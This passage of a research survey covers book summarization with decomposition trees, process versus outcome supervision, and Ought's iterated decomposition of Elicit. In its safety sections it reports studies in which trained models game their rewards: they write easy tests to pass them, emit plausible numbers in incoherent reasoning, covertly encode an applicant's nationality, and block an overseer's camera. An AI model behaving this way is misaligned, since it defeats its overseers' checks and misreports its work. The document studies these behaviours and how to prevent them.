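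On BookSum, a public collection of books with reference summaries, the large models beat the earlier systems. ROUGE counts overlapping words and phrases, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. The "oracle" in the last row picks the best sentences from the book using the reference summary, which the other systems don't use.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
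| T5, 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on BookSum | 39.46 | 7.69 | 13.77 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3, 6 billion, full tree | 36.79 | 7.22 | 14.84 | 0.125 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, full tree | 41.51 | 10.46 | 16.88 | 0.182 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, first subtree | 43.19 | 10.63 | 17.10 | 0.178 |
| Oracle that picks sentences from the book | 46.62 | 9.17 | 18.31 | 0.082 |

These scores are for the joined summaries from one level below the top of the tree, because the final summaries were much shorter than the references. GPT-3 may also have seen some BookSum texts in training.

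The result on NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about books and film scripts, was weaker. A separate question-answering model that read only the summaries scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L, against 32.0 for the best earlier system. OpenAI amended its original claim about this benchmark after learning of the better result. Memorization is a problem here too. GPT-3, given a few example questions but no summary, beat published systems on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it nearly tied. When Wu and colleagues replaced the names of many characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort.

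### What the summaries missed

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The most frequent complaint was that the model confused characters. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, Finn dies in a car crash and watches over the survivors, including her best friend Mo. One of the model's summaries, in which Mo dies in the crash, got a rating of 2. The model also had trouble with flashbacks and scene changes. It did better on nonfiction, and all six nonfiction books among the 40 ranked in the top 11 by average rating of the model's summaries.

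Wu and colleagues trace some of the mistakes to the decomposition itself. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal because the meaning is clear from the chapter and not from the chunk. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the ending, so the model leaves it out of the leaf summary. A slow build-up of love or resentment may consist of details that are each too small for any chapter summary, even though together they are the theme of the book. A better summarizer at each node wouldn't fix this, because whether a detail matters depends on text the node never reads. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned decomposition might help with some cases, but they doubt that it would solve all of them.

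In a small experiment, they added a question to every node's instructions, so that each call looked for an answer or for relevant information. Of 100 such trees, 29 ended in a correct answer, compared with 10 when the tree wrote an ordinary summary. A leaf evidently keeps more of the right details when its instructions include the question. This points to a partial remedy, but the whole tree has to run again for each new question.

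### Does a model with a long window need the tree?

For a few years, summarizing books with a decomposition tree remained standard, but without any training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-4, which then had an 8,000-token window, to summarize chunks of 100 recent books and merge the results. It compared this with updating one running summary chunk by chunk. Readers who saw only the summaries marked 353 confusing passages in the merged ones and 840 in the running ones. But the running summaries had more detail, and some readers preferred them for it. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used both methods for books too long for the model's window.

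Many current models can take in a whole book at once. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of 25 classics, one at a time, including *The Count of Monte Cristo* at close to 600,000 tokens. They also had the same models summarize each book from memory, given only the title and author. Model judges usually found the summaries based on the text more complete. But they mostly preferred the summaries from memory for *Ulysses*, and some combinations of summarizing model and judge strongly favored them for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. This suggests that the models did not use all of the text they were given in those cases.

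*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of the problem in newer models. The study matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes, for 150 novels and nine models with context windows above 500,000 tokens. Wikipedia summaries left out 22% of chapters, and models that had the full text left out 27% on average. GPT 5.4 left out only 17%, even counting summaries it wrote from the title alone. Having the full text also made models, especially larger ones, focus more on the second half of the novel than people do. Wu and colleagues' labelers had instead seen too much attention to the beginning.

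Neither study tried a tree on the same books. Ou and Lapata (2025) compared merging with a single reading on the same 194 books, all published after 2022, using Llama 3.1 in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. On a score from 0 to 100 for how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's, merging got 42.2 and a single reading got 35.2. This comparison favors the tree because the books averaged 133,000 tokens and the model's window held 128,000, so the single reading cut off the endings of many books. The two methods were about equally faithful to the text of the books.

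Ou and Lapata also tested something close to what Wu and colleagues had wanted, which was to give the upper nodes access to the book's text. Adding some source sentences to the summaries at each merging step raised the score to 45.6. Replacing the summaries with source sentences lowered it to 23.5, because minor details in the sentences took up room. In a manual check of one novel, 73% of the claims were correct when merging used both summaries and source sentences, compared with 59% for plain merging and 60% for a single reading. One book is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the scores.

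Trees may help even when the text fits in the context window. Xu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era*, used a tree of descriptions to pick out the relevant parts of a document. Four frontier models answered questions 1.72 points better on average with those parts than with the whole document, while reading 59% less. This may not carry over to book summaries, which have to cover the whole text, because a tree used for question answering can discard most of it.

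A tree is no longer necessary to get a book into a model, and it is unsettled whether one still improves the summary for the strongest models. Long context windows also remove one of the two reasons Wu and colleagues gave for never training a model to summarize a book in one call. The other reason was that a single call would save little computation, because most of the tree's computation goes into reading the book, which the single call also has to do.

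Human supervision is still limited by how fast people can read, as it was in 2021. Ou and Lapata checked only one book by hand, partly because earlier evaluators had paid $200 to $250 per book for about 10 hours of checking, not counting the reading. Models can't yet be trusted to do the checking instead. *FABLES* (2024), a large human evaluation of book summaries, found that models couldn't reliably spot unfaithful claims even with the full book in the prompt. *LongNovel* (2026), which tests newer models on summaries of texts of up to 100,000 tokens, still describes the task as challenging.

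## Supervising the steps or the final answer

The feedback on single nodes in OpenAI's book project was process supervision. Outcome supervision would have rated only the summary of the whole book, and a low rating would not have shown which of some 224 calls caused the problem. The same choice arises when one model writes all its steps in a single text. Most of the evidence comparing the two methods comes from such single-text solutions to math problems, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check the steps.

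### What the learner sees

A model receives a question $q$ and writes steps $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the last of which gives the answer. Let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let $r_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is valid and 0 if not. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) defines the kinds of supervision by what the learner observes. Under outcome supervision, the learner observes chains and their $R$. Under process supervision, it also observes $r_1, \dots, r_n$. An intermediate kind could label every $k$-th step. The learner sees the whole chain in every case, so the kinds differ only in which steps are labeled.

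Either kind of label can train a reward model, which scores chains that another model writes. An outcome reward model gives a single probability $f$ that the answer is right, and its loss on one chain is

$$-\big[R \log f + (1-R)\log(1-f)\big].$$

A process reward model reads the question and the steps so far, and gives a probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is valid. Its loss has a term for each step:

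$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[r_t \log p_t + (1-r_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

Comparing whole chains with a process reward model requires a rule for combining the $p_t$, and the choice of rule can change which chain ranks higher. Suppose one ten-step chain has nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2, while another has ten steps at 0.9. The averages are 0.91 and 0.90, so averaging slightly favors the first chain despite its probable mistake. The products are 0.18 and 0.35, so multiplying favors the second chain by a wide margin.

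Emadi makes the same point about adding up step rewards. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 99 out of 100 right on average, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Of 50 chains that a language model wrote for grade-school math problems, 16% earned at least 80% of the available step reward but ended in a wrong answer. Multiplying the step rewards instead weakens the training signal. At 95% accuracy per step over 100 steps, the signal from the product is only 0.6% as strong as from the sum. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the model improves.

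### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They measured two kinds of error on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The final-answer error is the share of answers that are wrong. The reasoning error is the share of *right* answers whose written steps contain a mistake, as judged by human annotators.

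One model learned to imitate full written solutions, which is a form of process supervision. Another started from a few examples in its prompt and learned by reinforcement learning from final answers alone. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with correct final answers, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained reasoning errors, which checking only the final answers would have missed. Outcome supervision did take far less labeling, since a number is much shorter than a worked solution.

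Using reward models in training and to pick the best of many sampled solutions closed much of the gap. The best results reduced the final-answer error from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues suggested that recognizing good steps may be easier for a reward model than working out the answer. If so, outcome labels can provide some process supervision.

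Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, collected step labels on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their labelers marked steps in solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To use the labelers' time well, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

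The reward models then picked one solution out of 1,860 for each of 500 test problems. The process reward model's picks were right 78.2% of the time and the outcome reward model's 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. Because the two reward models had different training data, the team also ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model supplied both kinds of labels, and process supervision again did better. Lightman and colleagues never trained the solver with these rewards, so their results show that step labels produce a better reward model but leave open whether they would produce a better solver.

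### Labels from rollouts

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgments. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with rollouts, which are completions sampled from a point in a solution. A step gets a high score if many rollouts from it reach the known answer.

Suppose a train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours, and the question is how far it goes in 4 hours at that speed. One solution begins "150 / 2.5 = 60". The trainer samples eight completions from there, and seven end in the right answer, 240. Another solution begins "150 / 2.5 = 50", and one completion in eight notices the slip and recovers. With $W$ rollouts, the estimate is

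$$\hat V = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} R_i,$$

or 0.875 for the first step and 0.125 for the second. *Math-Shepherd* calls this soft estimation. Its hard version labels a step 1 if any completion succeeds, so here both steps would get a 1, including the wrong one.

An estimate from eight rollouts is also noisy. A standard bound that Emadi uses guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the estimate is within 0.48 of the true success rate. Getting within 0.1 would take 185 rollouts per step, or 1,850 for a ten-step solution.

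The other problem, which more sampling can't fix, is that the estimate depends on the solver. It can be high for a wrong step if the solver is strong enough to recover, or low for a correct step if the solver is too weak to finish the problem. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for existing reward models on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Of two reward models built from the same 7-billion-parameter model, the one trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100 and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels scored 28.9. Their scores were close on grade-school problems (68.2 and 62.5) but far apart on the hardest set (44.3 and 7.7). Other teams have done better by combining rollouts with labels from a stronger model.

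Even a careful reader can label the wrong step as the error. Suppose a solution wrongly assumes that two events are mutually exclusive and adds their probabilities. The contradiction may only become visible two steps later, when the total is 1.2. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether each step supports the next one, as well as whether it follows from the steps before it. They prove that checking only against earlier steps can't find every break in the reasoning. This follows almost directly from their definitions, because they count a failure to support the next step as a break, and a check against earlier steps never examines that link. The proof doesn't guarantee that the additional steps flagged are the real source of the error, which their method needs a further stage to find.

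### Writing out the steps is not the same as splitting the work

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) compared three ways of training copies of a tiny transformer (11,856 parameters) to compute $(a \cdot b + c \cdot d) \bmod 10$ from 160 examples. One copy learned to give the answer directly. With process supervision, another copy learned from the same problems to write both products and their sum. The third method was a pipeline of two specialists, one trained on 80 multiplication examples and the other on 80 addition examples.

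Ootani ran each setup ten times and counted a run as a success if accuracy on new problems reached 70%. At the better of two training settings, neither the direct model nor the model that wrote out its steps succeeded in any run. The pipeline succeeded in all ten, averaging 89% accuracy. At the other setting, which penalized large weights less, the pipeline succeeded in four of ten.

Ootani attributes the difference to coverage. There are 10,000 combinations of four digits, so 160 examples cover 1.6% of them, but 80 examples cover 80% of the 100 pairs that a specialist can see. In many runs, the specialists memorized these pairs. One pipeline was 97% accurate when the final addition used a pair from training and 10% accurate when it didn't.

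But a random sample of 160 problems also contains about 80 of the 100 pairs $(a, b)$. The model that wrote out its steps therefore trained on roughly as many different first products as the specialist, and still failed. Unlike the specialist, which was never given $c$ and $d$, it had to learn that they don't affect the first product. This favors trees, in which each call reads only what it needs, but it is unclear how far the result carries over to language models that already know their multiplication tables.

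### How much to reward steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the reward for a single solver, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on GSM8K with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for long chains. The last column shows how many of 45 sampled solutions had logically sound reasoning.

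| Reward | Test accuracy | Sound reasoning, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 25 |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 18 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | – |
| Half and half | 57.40% | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 27 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 10 |

Process rewards clearly improved accuracy, but they also contained more information because they required a worked solution for every problem. The 33.13% baseline comes from answers without written steps, so part of the gain over it may come simply from writing out steps.

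The last column contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that process rewards gave more valid steps and chains closer to the right length. In the detailed results, the model trained only on process rewards had the fewest sound solutions, and its solutions were furthest from the reference length. GPT-4o, as judge, often found contradictions in its reasoning. The sample is small, but 10 out of 45 against 27 is a big difference. The reward was based on whether numbers matched, and the model learned to produce matching numbers in incoherent text. Adding just 10% outcome reward seems to have prevented much of this with little loss of accuracy.

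### When final answers teach a model to check steps

Fan and colleagues followed up on the surprising 2022 finding that a judge trained on outcomes can learn to recognize good steps. Their model judges solutions but doesn't solve problems itself. It reads a finished solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and judges whether the answer is right. Its reward depends only on this last judgment.

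After training on 3,200 solutions labeled only as right or wrong, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without special training, scored about 79, and o1-mini scored 87.9. The improvement depended on the model writing out its reasoning before giving labels. A similar model that started at 63.8 gained 13.9 points from training, but a version that gave its labels without reasoning first gained only 0.7.

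Fan and colleagues explain this with a bound. Let $Z$ be the judge's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $S$ what the judge has grasped before reasoning, and $P_e$ its error rate. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid S) \;\ge\; H(D \mid S) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, S).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning carries about the steps. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, minus the entropy $H_b$ of the judge's remaining error (treated as a yes-or-no event), minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. If half the solutions are right and the judge can't tell which at first glance, the first term is 1 bit. With a 10% error rate the second is 0.47 bits, and in mathematics the third is close to zero, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

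If the judge can guess the outcome with 90% accuracy at first glance, the first term falls to about 0.47 bits and the bound to zero. This shortcut case seems to occur in practice. When Fan and colleagues trained an older Qwen model in the same way, its verdicts kept improving while its step labels peaked early and then got worse. Gains were also smaller, averaging between 2.5 and 5.4 points, on tasks where the model judged agents that use tools. Such agents often fail because they leave out a necessary action, so there may be no wrong step to find.

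The theorem does not guarantee that the judge can locate errors. Reasoning that consisted only of "this solution is wrong" would satisfy the bound, because a correct verdict already gives some information about the steps, namely that at least one is bad. The model did learn to locate errors in the experiment, but this probably depended on it having learned to check solutions step by step before this training began.

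### Longer chains

The compounding of errors described earlier is a worst case for a chain. Guo (2026) proves in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that if each step goes wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever came before it, the chance of a wrong answer after $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A chain reaches this limit when errors are independent and it never recovers from one. In the 2022 results, many right answers came from chains with a wrong step, so real chains recover from errors or at least reach the right answer by luck.

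Emadi asks how many final results it takes to tell whether an early step was good. If step $t$ is followed by $n-t$ more, the number $N$ of results must be at least

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,n-t}\,\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta^2$ measures how much the state of the reasoning differs after a good and a bad step $t$, $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate allowed for the test, and $\eta$ is the share of the difference that remains after each further step. Since $\eta$ is below 1, $N$ grows exponentially with the number of steps from $t$ to the end. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million results, the test can tell a good step from a bad one at most about 110 steps before the end if $\eta = 0.9$, and about 32 if $\eta = 0.7$.

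The bound depends on $\eta$ and is less severe than its exponential form suggests. If a wrong step always ruins the answer and a sound chain goes wrong at each step with probability $e$, then $\eta$ is $1-e$. For a model that errs at 1% of steps, a million results reach back more than 1,100 steps. For one that errs at 30%, they reach back 32. Early steps are hard to judge more because the model is unreliable, or because later steps often overwrite earlier ones, than because the chain is long.

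The theorem also assumes that some summary of the reasoning so far contains everything relevant to what comes next. Emadi notes that adding detail to the summary can always ensure this. But added detail also makes different histories merge less often, which pushes $\eta$ towards 1 and makes the bound uninformative. The paper's main tests of the decay used artificial chains with ten states, where $\eta$ is known.

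The test in the theorem uses only the final results, but a pretrained model can also read step 3 and detect that 150 / 2.5 isn't 50. This is why 3,200 outcome labels could train a judge to find errors without contradicting the bound, which applies to learners with no prior knowledge of steps.

Theorists disagree about how much step labels help in general. In *Do we need to verify step by step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcome labels needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels. Emadi points out that this result requires training data that covers well what the trained model will do, and that the data needed for such coverage can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

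Emadi also argues that extra rollouts barely help, because rollouts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. On GSM8K, however many rollouts were sampled, they gave no more information than about 2.2 independent ones. This is a good reason to collect more problems instead of more attempts at the same problem. It doesn't undermine estimates like the one for the train, because completions sampled independently from one fixed step are independent given that step, as Emadi also assumes.

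If supervising outcomes isn't enough, checkpoints can be added along the chain. With $m$ evenly spaced checkpoints, the longest stretch without feedback is $n/(m+1)$ steps, rounded up, and Emadi proves that this spacing is the best possible when $\eta$ is constant. To keep the data requirement from exploding, the number of checkpoints must grow almost in proportion to the length of the chain. A decomposition tree may need fewer. In the 161-call tree from the first section, a leaf's answer passes through only four combining calls to reach the top, whereas the first step of a 161-step chain has 160 steps after it. The theorem covers only chains, so extending it to trees is plausible but unproven.

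### The safety argument for supervising steps

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, wanted process supervision for reasons other than accuracy, which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Ought tried to put the idea into practice with workflows that people could inspect and refine.

Their starting point is that many important questions have no outcome to train on, or have one that arrives too late. Examples include the transit comparison, long-range forecasts and policy decisions. People can still judge whether an argument about such a question is careful. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without first trying thousands of telescopes.

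The second part of the argument is that training powerful systems on outcomes can reward deception, as Christiano and colleagues also warned, and the harm may only become visible when it's too late to correct. A system built from steps that people understand and endorse has less room for a hidden strategy. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect that once a field has settled on training for outcomes, it will be hard to switch, so they want process-based systems to become competitive early.

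One objection to supervising steps is that steps are outputs too, so training for their approval favors steps that look good. Palandye and colleagues' model produced such steps under a simple automatic check. A human judge is harder to fool with matching numbers, but fluent prose is more likely to fool them. Even with better judges, each step can look fine while the steps together carry out a plan that nobody would approve. If early steps are also rewarded for the final result, training will strengthen the ones that set up the plan.

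### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, address this second version in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step $t$ with its own reward and all later ones. MONA cuts off the later ones and adds an overseer's approval $a_t$:

$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r_t + a_t.$$

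The optimization is short-sighted because nothing that happens after a step affects its reward, but when approving a step, the overseer can still judge whether it is likely to be useful later. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to take an early step that helps only through a trick the overseer doesn't foresee, even if the overseer never detects the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings where a model could cheat over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write easy tests, so its reward rose while its code got worse at the actual task. With MONA, a separate model judged the tests when they were written, and the problem didn't develop.

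In the second, a model was supposed to summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make decisions from the summaries. It was rewarded for decisions biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to covertly encode nationality in the summaries, and MONA prevented this. The third was a grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in more boxes. It learned to do this under ordinary training, but pushed in only one box under MONA.

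The experimenters knew the cheats in advance, and two of the settings had only two steps. The method also doesn't answer the first version of the objection, since a single step can still win approval by being persuasive instead of right. It is designed to make it hard for an agent to learn strategies its overseer wouldn't recognize, so the agent loses capability whenever the overseer fails to see why a good early step is good.

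Human step labels and the node comparisons in the book project evaluate a step when it's written, while rollout labels evaluate it by what happens afterward. Rollout labels therefore bring back the incentive that MONA removes. A developer could use them and call it process supervision, but would get none of the safety benefit that Ought had in mind.

### Practice since 2025

Most of the field now supervises the final answer instead. In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which described training a large model by reinforcement learning on whether its final answers were right and properly formatted. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had tried process reward models but gave up on them after finding that steps are hard to define outside mathematics, that human labels don't scale and automatic ones aren't reliable enough, and that the solver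 learns to exploit a learned reward model.

Other developers followed, and Palandye and colleagues observe that published methods in this line of work reward almost only final answers. The companies with the strongest closed models publish too little about their rewards for outsiders to know whether they also use step feedback.

Step feedback is still used in narrower roles. Some methods train on outcomes but use rollouts from intermediate points to decide which steps deserve credit. Others use a process judge to choose among finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues did. When Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight solutions to each problem, their trained judge reached 73.3% accuracy. Taking the most common answer gave 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. But the same model had already reached 72.8% before training, so a good general reasoning model now gets most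 of the benefit of a process reward model without any step labels.

All this works because the answers in these tasks are easy to check. Even on such tasks, outcome training does not directly supervise the model's written reasoning to keep it readable.

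## Refining a decomposition by hand

Ought applied its argument for supervising steps to Elicit, its AI research assistant, which answers questions about academic papers. It mostly kept the models' weights fixed. A developer read the output of each step, found the one that had caused a wrong answer, and rewrote it. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes this workflow and its use on three tasks. Rewriting steps this way improves the tree, and so any training data made from it.

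### The workflow

The loop has five steps:

1. Write the simplest program that splits the task at all. To find out what placebo a clinical trial used, the first version has two components: one selects the most relevant paragraph of the paper, and the other answers from that paragraph.
2. Run the program on papers for which people have already written correct answers, known as gold answers.
3. Score the results, by hand or with a model.
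4. For each wrong answer, look through the record of every call and find the component that failed.
5. Improve that component by splitting it further, giving it more context, having the model reason before it answers, or editing its prompt. Then return to step 2.

The developer stops when the score is good enough or the time or budget runs out.

Step 4 is hard to do with printed logs because even a modest program can make hundreds of calls. Ought therefore built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source tool that records the function calls in a Python program, including each prompt, each model response and any intermediate values the programmer marks. In a browser, the developer can expand the tree of calls, list all calls to one function side by side, or open a call to see its inputs, outputs and source code. ICE also colors the parts of a prompt that the program filled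 in, so the developer can easily spot a call that received the wrong paragraph.

ICE only displays the calls, so the developer has to work out which component failed. In the two-component program, if the selected paragraph doesn't contain the answer, selection failed. If it does and the answer is still wrong, the answering component failed. This works because the second call receives only what the first one passed on. Reppert and colleagues point out that with a chain of thought, nobody can verify that a written step led to the answer.

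A developer can also measure how much a component's errors lower the whole program's accuracy by replacing its output with the gold output. On one of the three tasks, the first version of the program answered 53% of questions correctly. When the researchers gave the answering component the correct paragraphs, accuracy rose to 77%. Better selection could therefore add up to 24 points, and the other 23 points of error came from the answering component, so the researchers worked on selection first.

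### The placebo question, version by version

A placebo is a sham treatment, given so that participants can't tell whether they received the real one. The program had to classify randomized trials by whether they used a placebo and describe the placebo if there was one. The test set had 48 trials for classification and 20 for description.

The baseline was the version Elicit's users had at the time. A small ranking model called monoT5 picked one paragraph, and text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, answered from it. This classified 34 trials correctly. In all 14 errors, it missed a placebo. In 10 the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, and in the other four it mentioned one without describing it fully. In a trial of vitamin C for sepsis, for example, the ranker picked a paragraph of results that mentions "the placebo group" in passing. Elsewhere the paper explains that those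 patients received an infusion of dextrose and water without the vitamin.

Reppert and colleagues blamed selection for all 14 errors. For the last four this is debatable, since a good reader would infer from "the placebo group" that there was a placebo. But improving selection would fix both kinds of error, so they replaced the classification component with two routes to an answer:

- The first route copied how the researchers read such papers themselves. It listed the groups in the trial, described each one, asked whether any looked like a placebo group, and checked whether participants could tell which group they were in.
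- The second asked of every paragraph whether it showed that the trial used a placebo. A fixed rule then combined the answers: "no" if any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo, otherwise "yes" if any indicated that there was one, and "no" if none did.

The program answered "yes" if either route did and the other didn't contradict it. In one trial, communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania received either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. The first route identified the placebo group, then concluded that participants could tell which treatment they had, and answered "unclear". The second route found a paragraph stating that the placebo bottles were "labeled identically", and so gave the right answer.

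The number of correctly classified trials rose to 47 out of 48. The traces showed that almost all of the gain came from the second route. Whenever the first route found a possible placebo, its later reasoning rejected it, as had happened with azithromycin. The score alone would not have revealed that the first route, half of the new component, was nearly useless.

The description component also began comparing paragraphs in pairs to rank them by relevance and answering from the best few, because the details are often scattered across a paper. Correct descriptions rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. Some of that gain came from the better classification, since the baseline did not describe placebos it had missed.

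| Version | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 71% | 25% |
| Baseline with a different selection method | 65% | 10% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword search, no language model | 94% | 10% |

The keyword program in the last row makes the classification result less impressive. It answers "no" if the paper contains words like "open-label", and otherwise "yes" if it contains words like "placebo". It got 45 trials right, two fewer than a decomposition that asks a model about every paragraph. Always answering "no" would have scored about 58%, assuming that the 20 trials in the description test were the only ones with a placebo. The description score is better evidence for the method, because keywords didn't help there, but it is only 13 out of 20, with a 95% confidence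 interval from about 41% to 85%.

### Adherence, and a test on other papers

For the second task, the program listed the experiments in a paper and the arms of each experiment (the groups given different treatments), then described how well participants in each arm kept to the treatment, known as adherence. Adherence is harder to find by keyword because papers describe it in many ways. The test set had 135 adherence answers.

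Most of the baseline's errors were answers of "not mentioned" when the paper did mention adherence, and every one of those came from selection. The new selection method uses the answering model itself. It gives the model one paragraph at a time with the question, and measures how likely the model is to reply, "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt." If the reply has $t$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_t$, the paragraph's score is

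$$s = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_i\Big),$$

the geometric mean of those probabilities. A low score suggests that the paragraph does contain an answer, and the program keeps every paragraph below a threshold. The share of relevant paragraphs that it found rose from 9% to 76%.

The traces then showed that the answering component often left out details. For one trial, it reported good compliance but omitted the participants' average daily intake of 400 kcal, which the gold answer included. Reppert and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, each with a question, a supporting paragraph and an expert's answer. These indicated how much detail to include without an explicit rule.

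They then tried the same program on QASPER, a dataset of questions about natural language processing papers. They sampled 100 questions and judged whether each answer meant the same as the expert's.

| Version | Experiments (50) | Arms (50) | Adherence (135) | QASPER (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| New selection, then a step to discard surplus paragraphs | 60% | 70% | 54% | 53% |
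| New selection and worked examples | 70% | 86% | 70% | 69% |

The 53% baseline for adherence is low, because the papers gave no information about adherence for 79 of the 135 arms, and a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%. The final program is far more useful than such a program. It missed existing information only 18 times, compared with 51 for the baseline, though it also gave a made-up answer more often when there was no information (12 times instead of 6). The reported p-value of 0.006 treats the 135 answers as independent, but many of them come from the same trial or paper, and Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that the true value is somewhat higher.

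The versions ranked in the same order on QASPER as on adherence, which Reppert and colleagues take as some evidence that the decomposition carries over to other domains. This is a fairly small step, though, because both tasks involve finding and reporting a passage in one academic paper. The worked examples for QASPER also came from QASPER, so only the program's structure carried over. On the placebo question, the new selection method did slightly worse than the baseline (second row of the earlier table).

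### From a refined program to training data

A refined program can supply both node pairs (the inputs and outputs of single calls) and answer pairs. For node pairs, the developer can sometimes use gold outputs instead of the program's own. The gold answers for adherence came with their supporting paragraphs, so they contain the correct outputs for both selection and answering. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from August 2022, the team said it's much easier to collect good feedback on a small subtask, such as whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, than on whether a study was double-blind (neither participants nor researchers knew who received which treatment).

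Ought did train components this way. For adherence, Reppert and colleagues used several weak models to find candidate paragraphs in thousands of papers, then had experts check those the models agreed on. The paragraphs the experts rejected became difficult negative examples. Fine-tuning on this data raised accuracy on the selection subtask from 72% to 94%. But the best version of the program used the probability-based method, which needs data only to set a threshold. Reppert and colleagues would return to fine-tuning for tasks that are hard to describe but easy to collect data for, or when a small model's speed matters.

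Ought's April 2022 plan, *Elicit*, describes an earlier case. Elicit answers a user's question with one sentence from each relevant abstract, and GPT-3 sometimes made these sentences up. Fine-tuning in late 2021 made the answers clearer and more relevant but at first increased the fabrications. Further rounds of fine-tuning on better data reduced them. In an online comment, Stuhlmüller estimated the remaining share of misrepresentations at about 10%, which he called unacceptable.

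Stuhlmüller also described how decompositions could produce answer pairs. Experts who decompose questions are in effect writing an algorithm, which a developer can run on a very large outside dataset to generate training examples. But Reppert and colleagues list distillation only as future work, as a way to make complex decompositions cheaper. Elicit has since become an independent company, and its founders still presented process supervision as their approach in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview. Neither Ought nor Elicit appears to have reported distilling a whole program.

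One reason may be that Ought wanted to keep the parts separate. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) warns that tuning a whole system for a single score soon leaves components that nobody can interpret on their own. For a search engine, it proposes distilling each subquestion into its own small network, which keeps the tree. Distilling the whole program would remove the intermediate results that ICE was built to display.

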